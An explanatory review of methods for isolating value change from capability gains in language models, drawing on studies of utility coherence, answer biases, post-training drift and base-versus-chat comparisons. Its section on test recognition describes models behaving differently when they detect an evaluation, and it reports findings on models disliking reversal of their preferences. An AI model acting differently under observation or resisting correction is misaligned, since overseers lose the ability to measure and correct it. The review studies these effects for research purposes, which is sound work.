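# Experimental designs that hold capability fixed to isolate value change in language models

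## What does it mean to hold capability fixed, and why is it needed?

Researchers who put the same questions to an old language model and a new one often find that the two state different preferences about which of two outcomes is better. The new model's values may have changed, or it may only read the question more accurately, reason better about what each option involves, or keep to the answer format more reliably. Holding capability fixed means designing the comparison so that these differences in ability can explain little or none of the result. Some researchers compare models of the same size that share a starting point, and some use statistics to subtract the part of the difference that test scores predict. Others add questions that have nothing to do with values, train a value into or out of a model, or change a model's ability without changing its value training.

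### The scale results of 2025

The problem became pressing when *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) reported that language models' preferences become more orderly as the models become more capable.

They started from 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed a model two of these outcomes, labelled A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and required a one-letter reply. This is a forced choice, since the model has no option to abstain. They repeated each pair twenty times, ten in each order, so that a model that always answers "A" would choose each outcome equally often and be recorded as having no preference.

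Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about, so Mazeika and colleagues queried 8,965 of them. After a random first round, an algorithm mainly chose pairs whose outcomes looked close in value and had not come up often.

To turn the choices into numbers they fitted a Thurstonian model, a standard tool from the psychology of judgement. It gives each outcome $o$ a utility that varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean $\mu_o$ and variance $\sigma_o^2$. If the utilities of two outcomes vary independently, the probability that the model picks $x$ over $y$ depends only on the gap between their means, measured against their combined spread:

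$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}, \qquad P(x \succ y) = \Phi(z).$$

The function $\Phi$ turns the gap $z$ into a probability, equal to the share of the area under a standard normal curve that lies below $z$. Two outcomes with equal means give 50%. If the means are one unit apart and each variance is 0.5, the formula gives about 84%. The fitting procedure adjusts 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for every outcome, until the predicted probabilities match the observed shares as closely as possible. The researchers then tested the fitted utilities on pairs they had held back. If the utilities predict most of those choices, a single noisy ranking describes the model's preferences well.

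The main text counts 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models (the appendix lists 33). For each one the researchers plotted their measures against its accuracy on MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, which served as the yardstick of scale. These are the correlations they found:

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average confidence: how lopsided the twenty answers to a pair are | 0.87 |
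| Probability of a preference cycle (logarithm) | −0.79 |
| Accuracy of the fitted utilities on held-back pairs | 0.76 |
| Gap between the utility of a gamble and the average utility of its prizes | −0.87 |
| Spread of utilities among models with similar MMLU scores | −0.98 |
| Corrigibility score: acceptance of having its preferences reversed | −0.64 |

A model has a preference cycle when it picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. Mazeika and colleagues report a rate below 1% for the largest models, although the figure they later gave for OpenAI's GPT-4o works out to about 2.5%. The spread measure shows that more capable models have more similar utilities, which they call utility convergence. They suspect that pretraining on overlapping text is the cause. To measure corrigibility, they described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had flipped, and tested whether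 the model disliked such a future more when the flip was larger. More capable models did, though the researchers add that this does not show that current models actively resist change.

### Two readings of the same trends

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems "emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense" as models scale up. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* restates this for a general audience, saying that language models rank outcomes systematically and optimise for values they have learned, rather than being passive tools that reflect biases in their training data.

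Every number in the table could be correct and that conclusion could still be wrong. Suppose a small model and a large one have the same underlying ranking of the 500 outcomes, but the small one misreads many of the questions. Its answers will split closer to fifty-fifty and contain more cycles, and any utility function will fit them worse. Its utilities will also differ from those of other small models, because each makes its own errors, while large models with few errors will have similar utilities. A gain in reliability would therefore produce most of the results in the table even if values did not change. The measure that uses gambles depends on ability even more directly, since a model that cannot weigh a 50% chance of $100 will fail it whatever its values. Corrigibility fits this explanation less well. Better comprehension would explain the falling score only if the small models already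 had the same dislike of reversals and their answers were too noisy to show it.

Mazeika and colleagues report evidence on the other side. They ran their procedure on a simulated respondent that flips a coin, and the fitted utilities predicted 50.3% of its held-back choices, against 92.0% for GPT-4o. Average confidence was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the coin, which is above 50% because twenty flips rarely split evenly. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. Finally, they trained linear probes, simple predictors that take a model's internal activations as input, to recover the utilities. The probes did little better than chance on the smaller models but approached the accuracy of the fitted utilities on the largest.

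The coin comparison shows that the preferences of a model like GPT-4o are not noise. However, the dispute depends on small models, which the comparison does not address. They may lack values, or they may have values that were badly measured. The probes do not help much here because they were trained on the same forced choices, and a probe can learn little from noisy choices. The results therefore establish that large models have ordered preferences, but not whether scale created that order or made it measurable.

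Differences in what models believe can also distort measurements of their values, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section. Their prompts don't specify the initial state of the world. A model that believes cancer has already been cured may therefore give a low utility to the outcome "cancer has been cured", and appear indifferent to cancer because of that mistaken belief. The researchers write that they saw little distortion of this kind in practice.

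### Capability, propensity and value

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as a hidden property of a system that explains and predicts its success across tasks, where more of the property always means more success. A model's capability is what it can do when it tries, and researchers usually estimate it from scores on tasks with correct answers. A propensity is any systematic tendency in behaviour, such as a bias, a style or a taste for risk. More of a propensity is not necessarily better, since a system with too little risk aversion is reckless and one with too much never acts. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a subject can do from what it tends to do, and includes values as one family among its 28 propensities, alongside needs, personality traits and others.

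In one definition from social psychology, values are socially shared standards that guide behaviour. Experiments on language models can use a definition that assumes less, in which a value is a lasting tendency to favour some outcomes over others across many situations. This definition assumes nothing about feelings or consciousness, but it requires more than a stated preference, which is just the option a model picks when asked directly.

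An example from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shows how easily propensities and capabilities are confused. A system must choose the pot that holds more money, and the red pot holds $100 while the blue one holds $101. A system with a slight preference for red takes the red pot and fails. A system that has no colour preference but is bad at comparing numbers may also take the red pot, and a researcher who sees only the choice cannot tell which fault produced it. Raising the blue pot to $200 makes both faults less likely to show. The same researchers say that existing tests of propensities often conflate them with capability when the situations vary in difficulty.

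Capabilities and values both come from training, which has two broad stages. Pretraining on text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, through demonstrations, comparisons between answers, or rewards. Developers do most of their deliberate work on a model's values in post-training, but this stage also makes models better at following instructions and solving problems. The models listed in *Utility Engineering* (2025) are all chat models, so they had all been through post-training, and they came from seven developers who trained them differently. Models with higher MMLU scores therefore tend to differ from the others in size, pretraining text and post-training all at once, and a correlation with MMLU score across these models can't show which of those differences is responsible.

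### Coherence is not content

The claim that values "emerge with scale" conflates two properties that could change with scale. Preference coherence is how well a model's choices fit a single consistent ranking of outcomes. Preference content is which outcomes the model ranks above which. If a perfectly consistent ranking were reversed, the model's least preferred outcome would become its most preferred. The new ranking would still have no cycles, and a utility function would fit it exactly as well, so every coherence score would stay the same despite the change in content. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly observes that expected utility theory, the formal account of consistent choice under uncertainty, does not specify which preferences an agent should have.

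Confidence, cycles, utility fit and the handling of gambles all measure coherence, while convergence and corrigibility concern content. Mazeika and colleagues also measured other aspects of content, not all of which change with scale. They scored outcomes for how much power each would give an AI, and correlated the scores with each model's utilities. The fit with coercive power, the kind that rests on physical force, fell as MMLU accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.64). The fit with non-coercive power hardly changed (0.12), and neither did the fit with outcomes in which the AI spreads copies of itself or of similar systems (0.20). Coherence rose steeply over the same range of models, but that trend alone could not have predicted how these three tendencies would change.

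Even the rise in coherence with capability depends on the test. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found no such rise when they varied the outcomes by degrees. But for studying value change, the content of a model's preferences matters more than their coherence, because a model can follow the same ranking more consistently without coming to favour anything new.

### The total effect and the direct effect

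Training affects a model's capability and its values, and both of these affect its answers. A change in training can therefore reach the answers by two routes. Let $P(t, c)$ be the share of occasions on which a model with training $t$ and capability $c$ picks one outcome over another. The total effect of replacing an old model with a new one is

$$P(t_{\text{new}}, c_{\text{new}}) - P(t_{\text{old}}, c_{\text{old}}),$$

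which is simply the difference that anyone observes who puts the question to both models. The direct effect is the part that does not pass through capability:

$$P(t_{\text{new}}, c) - P(t_{\text{old}}, c),$$

with the same $c$ on both sides. Holding capability fixed means trying to estimate this second quantity.

Suppose the old model picks an outcome 60% of the time and the new one picks it 80% of the time, a total effect of 20 points. If the old training would have produced 75% at the new model's level of capability, then the direct effect is 5 points, and the other 15 came from better reading or reasoning. The direct effect also depends on $c$, the level at which capability is held fixed. If $c$ is so low that neither model can follow the question and both answer at random, the direct effect is zero however much their values differ, so matching the models at that level is useless.

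Which effect to measure depends on who is asking. A company about to replace the model in a product needs the total effect, because its customers will get the new model's answers whatever produced them. A researcher who suspects that a new round of post-training has shifted a model's values needs the direct effect. However, the 75% in the example cannot be observed, because nobody can give the old model the new model's abilities and change nothing else. The experimental designs are all substitutes for that comparison.

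Holding capability fixed also has a drawback, because capability may change values as well as answers. One of the 500 outcomes is that the United States introduces a national carbon tax. Suppose a more capable model ranks the tax higher than its predecessor did because it works out more of the consequences. If both models favour lower emissions to the same degree, only a belief has changed, and a comparison at equal capability rightly excludes the shift. But suppose the more capable model can follow an argument about animal suffering that the older one could not, and as a result it favours outcomes to which the older model was indifferent, consistently and across many situations. By the definition above, this is a change in values caused by greater understanding. Holding capability fixed removes this change along with the misreadings. A study could therefore find no difference at equal capability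 even if values shift every time models improve.

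## How can greater capability look like a change in values?

A newer model that shares an older one's values can still answer value questions differently. It may understand the questions better, follow the answer format more closely, guess less often, know more about an outcome's consequences, or recognise that it is being tested. Some of these differences only make a preference look stronger or weaker, but others can reverse the answer, which a researcher may mistake for a change in values.

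### Guessing

Suppose a model has to choose between outcomes x and y. When its answer depends on what the options say, it picks x with probability $p$. On a share $g$ of occasions, its guessing rate, the answer does not depend on the options at all and lands on x half the time. The researcher then observes x with probability

$$P_{\text{obs}} = (1-g)\,p + \frac{g}{2}.$$

If $p$ is 0.9, an older model that guesses 60% of the time will pick x 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 66% of the time. A newer model that guesses 10% of the time will pick it 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 86% of the time. The share rises by 20 points although $p$ is the same in both models. In the Thurstonian model from the previous section, the two shares correspond to gaps $z$ of about 0.41 and 1.08, so the preference appears more than two and a half times as strong in the newer model.

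Subtracting one half from both sides shows what guessing cannot do:

$$P_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac12 = (1-g)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

Since $1-g$ is never negative, guessing can shrink the observed preference for x, or remove it entirely when $g$ reaches 1, but cannot turn it into a preference for y. If an old model picks x 60% of the time and a new one picks it 40% of the time, over enough repetitions to exclude chance, different rates of 50/50 guessing do not explain the result.

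This protection covers only pairs that the researcher asked about directly. A model may guess more on some questions than on others, so a strong preference on a confusing question ($p$ = 0.9, $g$ = 0.6, observed 66%) can look weaker than a mild preference on a clear one ($p$ = 0.7, $g$ = 0.1, observed 68%). This matters when researchers infer a ranking from a sample of pairs, as Mazeika and colleagues did. If researchers compare x and y only with a third outcome, and the description of x is more confusing, the fitted ranking may put y above x even though a direct question would have shown that the model prefers x.

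### Position and letter

The formula also assumes that guesses split evenly, and language models' guesses often don't. Many models lean towards the option labelled A, or towards whichever option comes first. Suppose that 90% of each model's guesses land on the letter A, and everything else stays as in the example. The share of answers that favour x now depends on where the researcher prints it:

| Position of x | Older model (guesses 60% of the time) | Newer model (guesses 10% of the time) |
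|---|---|---|
| Always option A | 90% | 90% |
| Always option B | 42% | 82% |
| Half the time each | 66% | 86% |

If a researcher always printed x as option B, the older model would appear to prefer y and the newer one x, even though both have the same preference. Always printing x as option A would show no difference between them. Asking in both orders and averaging the results removes the effect of the lean toward option A, so the only remaining distortion is that guessing makes the preference look weaker.

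A bias toward certain answer letters can also produce a false trend with model size. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The models had between 110 million and 175 billion parameters, the usual measure of model size. For each question, they computed the entropy of the probabilities that the model gave to the answer letters, scaled so that 1 means all answers are equally likely and 0 means one answer is certain.

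When the answer choices were listed in the survey's own order, the entropy of the base models' answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which could look like larger models holding more balanced views. But entropy rose similarly across questions, even those that people answer very differently. A given model had similar entropy on the question about a person's sex and the one about whether the person had given birth in the past year, although Americans split almost evenly on the first and most answer "No" to the second.

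Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then asked each question with its answers in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders when there were too many, while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. Across all orders, an unbiased model would choose each letter equally often. Every model was substantially biased towards A, particularly those with a few billion parameters or fewer. When the researchers averaged over the orders, the base models' answers were close to uniform at every size, and the trend disappeared.

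In that experiment the option labelled A always came first, so the result could not show whether the models favoured the letter or the position. The researchers then tested five families of base models, shuffling letters and positions separately, so that "B. Male" might appear above "A. Female", and collecting 3,000 responses for each model and question. Both biases tended to fall as models grew, but position bias fell more, and letter bias remained common at all sizes. When the researchers replaced B with I, which is even more common than A at the start of English sentences, small models favoured I. Using letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, reduced letter bias somewhat but increased position bias, so changing the letters does not remove the need to shuffle the options.

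A base model has no sex or health insurance, so its answers to these questions were unsurprisingly uninformative once the bias was gone. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got very similar results with surveys of political and social opinion, where a model could in principle have a view.

### Misreading the options

Misreading can distort results more than guessing because the errors can all point the same way. For example, a weak reader that opposes torture may favour the outcome "A court overturns a ban on torture" because it reacts to the words "ban on torture", while a better reader with the same attitude will reject it. Suppose a model rejects the ruling with probability 0.9 when it reads correctly, but reads the sentence backwards 70% of the time. It will then reject the ruling only 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of the time, and seem to favour torture by about two to one. Swapping the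 order of the options does not help, because the model misreads the sentence in either position.

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave nine models opinion-poll questions in the original wording, and again with typing errors or scrambled letters of a kind that doesn't change people's answers. The errors shifted every model's answers by statistically significant amounts. Among Meta's Llama 2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the shifts did not shrink steadily with size. Post-training seemed to make the shifts larger. Where a base model and its chat version both shifted significantly, the chat version shifted more in 23 of 29 comparisons, and the effect was 81% larger on average.

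These models are old, and coping with bad spelling is only a small part of comprehension. But the result is a reason not to use a model's size to estimate how well it reads a particular set of questions.

### Knowing what an outcome leads to

A model can read an option perfectly and still not know what would follow from it. Suppose the outcome is that antibiotics go on sale everywhere without a prescription. A simple way to score an outcome $o$ is to add up the values $v(c)$ of its consequences, each weighted by how likely the model takes it to be:

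$$U(o) = \sum_c P(c \mid o)\, v(c).$$

Suppose two models both assign a value of +1 to easier treatment and −3 to widespread drug resistance, and both give free sale a 100% chance of making treatment easier. The older model gives widespread resistance a 10% chance, for a total of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The newer model gives it a 60% chance, for a total of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. If the status quo counts as zero, the older model favours free sale and the newer one opposes it.

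The values $v$ are identical, and only the probabilities have changed. Repeating or reordering the question will not reveal this, because both models answer consistently. A researcher can reduce the problem by stating the consequences in the option, for example by adding that resistant infections become common, but weaker models are more likely to misread the longer option.

### Answer format and refusals

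Researchers can only score answers given in a usable form. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, asked 11 models to sort 400 short texts into two categories. Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model gave usable answers for only 60% of the texts, while the three-billion-parameter version did so for 97.5%. Manek left the unusable answers out of the accuracy figures, as is common.

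Leaving out refusals is harmless if the answers are missing at random. But suppose a model would pick x in 60 cases out of 100 and y in 40, and it refuses to answer in 45 of the 60 because x is politically sensitive. That leaves 15 choices of x and 40 of y, so the researcher records a 27% preference for x instead of 60%.

Response rates can change abruptly between versions of one model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put 1,506 questions from American opinion polls to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March version answered 97.6% of them and the June version 22.1%. In one example, the June version replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions. The older GPT-3.5 answered almost everything in both months, but 27% of its answers changed between them. Rerunning the same version changed 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0%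 for June, so chance does not account for the 27%. The changes could reflect different opinions or something else, such as a bias toward certain answer letters.

Refusing is a propensity, and post-training can instil it deliberately. A fall in the response rate from refusals therefore isn't a fall in capability, but researchers studying which outcomes a model prefers still lose data, as they would if the model were unable to answer.

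The answer format can change which model looks most biased. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) used 360 questions from BBQ, a benchmark of short scenes that tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes. They asked each question as multiple choice, as a statement to rate on an agreement scale, and as an open question. Of three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, Mistral 7B was the most biased in multiple choice and the least biased in open answers. In multiple choice, the order of the options sometimes changed the apparent direction of the bias.

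Part of the explanation is that models declined to commit more often when they answered freely. The scoring counted refusals, remarks that the scene was ambiguous and answers that missed the point as "unknown", which is treated as unbiased. Merzlyakova and colleagues also point out that a new format changes the task as well as the way of replying, since rating one statement is a different decision from choosing between two. Their three models are similar in size, so the study shows an effect of format, not of capability. Still, if an older and a newer model handle a format differently, a difference between them in that format alone is weak evidence about their values.

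### Recognising a test

As a model becomes more capable, better reading and less guessing bring its answers closer to its preferences, but recognising a test can move them further away. Suppose that in ordinary conversations, an old and a new model both pick, 30% of the time, outcomes that give an AI more power. The new model recognises when it is being surveyed, and then picks such outcomes only 10% of the time. A researcher who relies on the survey will conclude that the new model cares less about power.

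Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen et al., 2025) describes earlier work identifying cues that reveal a test, including vocabulary specific to evaluations, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges. The forced choices that Mazeika and colleagues used are also unlike most of what users type.

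Researchers disagree about whether models get better at recognizing tests as they become more capable. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) studied 15 models from four families, with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. They built linear probes to tell test prompts from real-use prompts and scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random test prompt above a random real-use prompt, where 0.5 is chance. The best probe's distance from 0.5 grew with model size along a power law. However, they excluded the Qwen models, which did not fit the trend, because they suspected that these models had seen benchmark questions in training.

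Manek used the same 400 test texts and a similar probe but covered more sizes within each family, and found no steady rise. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the score fell with size, from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it rose to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and then partly recovered. When asked directly whether a text came from a test, the smallest Gemma 2 model was right 77% of the time and the largest 51%. Since the methods are so similar, the disagreement probably comes from the choice of models. If so, the power law does not hold for language models in general.

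Neither study covers the strongest models, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites findings that frontier models, when asked, can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, recount that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

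Heidari and colleagues compared successive training stages of Olmo 3, whose developers publish the intermediate versions. A probe could already separate tests from real use in the base models, and it did so better after the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from example answers. But across six models from four families, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that the model had noticed a test, so a researcher can't rule out recognition by reading the transcripts.

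There is better evidence that recognising an assessment changes a model's answers. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha et al., 2024) varied how many questions from a standard personality questionnaire models saw, which affects how easily they can infer that they are being assessed. Their answers moved towards socially desirable traits, by 1.20 human standard deviations in GPT-4 and 0.98 in Llama 3, and the bias seemed larger in more recent models. Reversing the wording of the questions reduced the shift but did not remove it, so a habit of agreeing with statements does not fully explain it. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports a similar pattern for values, with models avoiding expressing less respectable ones, such as hedonism, when asked directly but revealing them in response to indirect prompts.

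The direction of the effect is hard to predict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises a 2025 experiment in which Abdelnabi and Salem strengthened or weakened models' internal representation of being tested. Safety-relevant behaviour changed by different amounts and in different directions across models. In other work, models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely. Researchers therefore can't apply one standard correction for test recognition to every model's answers.

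### When a change in behaviour looks like lost capability

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. In the first version of their 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse.

An earlier test of whether GPT-4 could identify primes used 500 numbers, all of them prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) therefore tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They argue that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only the default guess had changed. If the right answer is always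 "yes", a change in the default guess can look like a change in ability. A preference question that always lists the same outcome as option A has the same flaw, because the model may only have changed how often it picks A.

Chen and colleagues later revised the paper and tested 500 primes and 500 composites. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. If a model either works out the right answer or guesses, its accuracy on a balanced set is $1-g/2$, where $g$ is the share of questions it guesses, whichever way the guesses lean. On that assumption, GPT-4's guessing rate rose from 32% to about 98%. GPT-4's June accuracy supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since a model that always answers "composite" would score 50%. Its March accuracy fits their account less well, because a model that only guessed would not reach 84%. The two tests'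 different composites may explain the mismatch. Narayanan and Kapoor used only numbers with no factor below 30, whereas the revised paper sampled composites of every kind, many of which are even or end in 5. The March version may have recognised the easy ones and answered "prime" to the rest.

Even so, the drop to 51.1% does not prove that GPT-4 lost an ability. Although the models were prompted to reason step by step, in the first version's data the March model's replies averaged 821 characters and the June model's fewer than four, so the June model was no longer attempting the calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that models acquire their capabilities in pretraining, which developers do not repeat, and that later fine-tuning mostly changes which of them a model displays. Their argument is based on how developers build models, and the prime-number results cannot confirm it.

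In the paper's programming test of 50 easy problems, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, the March version still passed 52% and the June version passed 70%.

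## What does comparing same-size models with different post-training show?

If developers rarely repeat pretraining, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, the March and June versions of GPT-4 probably had the same base model and differed only in post-training. Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm this or see what the post-training contained. Researchers can make the same kind of comparison deliberately with openly released models. They ask the same value questions of models with the same number of parameters, ideally made from one base model, and attribute differences in the answers to post-training.

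### The weak form and the strong form

In the weak form of this design, researchers compare released models of roughly equal size from different developers, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Size can't explain much of a difference between these two, but their pretraining text and post-training also differ, and either could be responsible. In the strong form, one team post-trains several versions of a single base model, changing one ingredient at a time. These versions share the same pretraining, so it can't explain why their answers differ.

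The values a model shows after post-training can depend heavily on the starting model. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained every combination of two starting models, two sets of feedback data and two training algorithms. They gave the resulting models scenes in which a speaker must comment on something like a friend's bad cake, and inferred from each model's word choices how much weight it put on being informative and on being kind. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, but the choice of starting model seemed to affect them more than the feedback data or the algorithm did. A comparison between a Llama and a Qwen model could therefore pick up a difference that the latest training did not create. The developers had already post-trained both starting models, so the result does not show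 how much of the difference came from pretraining.

Two teams sometimes post-train the same base model, which gives a comparison close to the strong form. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chat model and Tulu 3, from the research institute Ai2, are one such pair. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested both on scenarios in which breaking a rule would bring a benefit. In one, a hospital employee can save her job by understating a waiting time. The paper asked each model in one call which option was right, and in another call to choose an option as the employee. It measured how much more probability the model gave to the rule-breaking option when acting than when judging, then subtracted the same gap measured in a version of the scenario without the pressure.

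Over 586 scenarios, the result was 0.028 for Meta's model (95% interval 0.020 to 0.036) and 0.001 for Tulu 3 (−0.007 to 0.010). Both models moved by more than 0.6 when ordered to break the rule, so the test could have detected a sizeable gap in Tulu 3. The two models share the same pretrained weights, which leaves post-training as the explanation. However, the effect is small, at under three percentage points of probability, and the comparison can't identify which part of Meta's training produced it.

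### Tracing stances through training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, used the strong form and measured models repeatedly during training. They started from four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They trained each on demonstrations from either WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that a language model generated.

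They then continued with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as preferred. They used two public datasets of such pairs, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and three algorithms:

- PPO trains a separate model to score answers, then rewards the language model for high scores and penalises it for moving away from its starting point.
- DPO needs no scoring model. It directly raises the probability of the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to the starting model.
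- SimPO drops the comparison with the starting model, and its training signal fades once the preferred answer leads by a set amount.

To measure values, Bhatia and colleagues asked each model 550 open questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 92%. Because the models wrote free text, a bias towards the letter A could not affect the results.

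Averaging over the answers gives three probabilities per topic, one for each stance. If $v_t(T)_s$ is the probability of stance $s$ on topic $T$ at training step $t$, the drift magnitude between steps $t$ and $t'$ is

$$M_s = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s.$$

Drift time is the fraction of training steps before a stance first comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. If support peaks at 0.50 and first enters that interval at step 100 of 1,000, the drift time is 0.1.

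Training on demonstrations changed stances early and by large amounts. When Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, and that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts followed the stances in the training data. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive, although neither dataset was designed to teach views on immigration.

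These shifts may not be changes in values. Bhatia and colleagues sampled 500 of the neutral WildChat examples, of which 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Much of the drift towards neutrality may therefore be a learned habit of declining to answer, which hides the side a model favours without changing it. The Alpaca result could similarly reflect a general tendency to agree, a bias that earlier research had found in synthetic training data.

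Preference optimisation on the two public datasets changed stances less. With UltraFeedback, support for abortion rose by 0.05 to 0.11 depending on the algorithm, and support for immigration by 0.02 to 0.18. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which is fair for most of them, but support for climate action rose by 0.27 under SimPO.

They suspected that the small changes came from the data rather than the method. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so a model can learn little about values by comparing them. To test this, they had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained one set of models with the supportive answers marked as preferred and another set with the labels reversed. The table shows how far each algorithm moved Llama 3 3B, previously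 trained on WildChat, towards the preferred stance.

| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The finding that demonstrations set most of a model's values therefore holds for these common datasets, but a developer whose preference data contrasts values more sharply could get a different result. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Josh Engels and colleagues that reports a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini, so the finding may extend beyond small open models.

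The comparison between algorithms is weaker evidence. DPO used a learning rate twenty times that of PPO and SimPO, so part of its larger effect may come from making larger updates to the model. The results for models trained on Alpaca are also uncertain, because the appendix lists identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen, and at least one set is presumably a mistake.

### Base models against their post-trained versions

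Researchers can also compare a base model with the chat model made from it. The largest study of this kind measures similarity to human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. They gave each transcript to models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families and recorded the probability each model assigned to what the participant did next.

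Post-trained models were worse than their base models at predicting people in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models got better at predicting people.

A less interesting explanation is that post-training makes a model's output more deterministic. Suppose 70% of people press the left key. A base model that gives "left" a probability of 0.7 has an average log loss, the standard penalty for poor probability estimates, of 0.61. A post-trained model that gives it 0.95 has a loss of 0.93, because it assigns a probability of only 0.05 to what the other 30% do. "Left" is still the most likely response under both models, so both predict correctly 70% of the time. If post-training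 only made output more deterministic, this accuracy would stay the same or improve. Binz and colleagues found that it fell, so the models' most likely responses must have changed too.

That still isn't evidence of changed values. The gap was widest in experiments on reasoning and on language. A model that has learned to solve reasoning problems correctly will fail to predict the mistakes people make on them, so a gain in capability alone could produce the gap in the reasoning experiments. The study shows that post-training does more than make behaviour less random, but it was not designed to separate ability from preference.

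Studies that directly compare the values of base and chat models find no common direction of change. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined whether models prioritize cultural norms or personal preferences. Instruction training moved Llama furthest towards personal preferences and Qwen slightly towards them, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards norms. Results also depend on the measure. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), the change in a model's answers to a values questionnaire did not consistently match the change in a second profile of the same ten values. Comparing one pair of models on one measure is therefore weak evidence for any general claim about how post-training changes values.

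### Equal size is not equal capability

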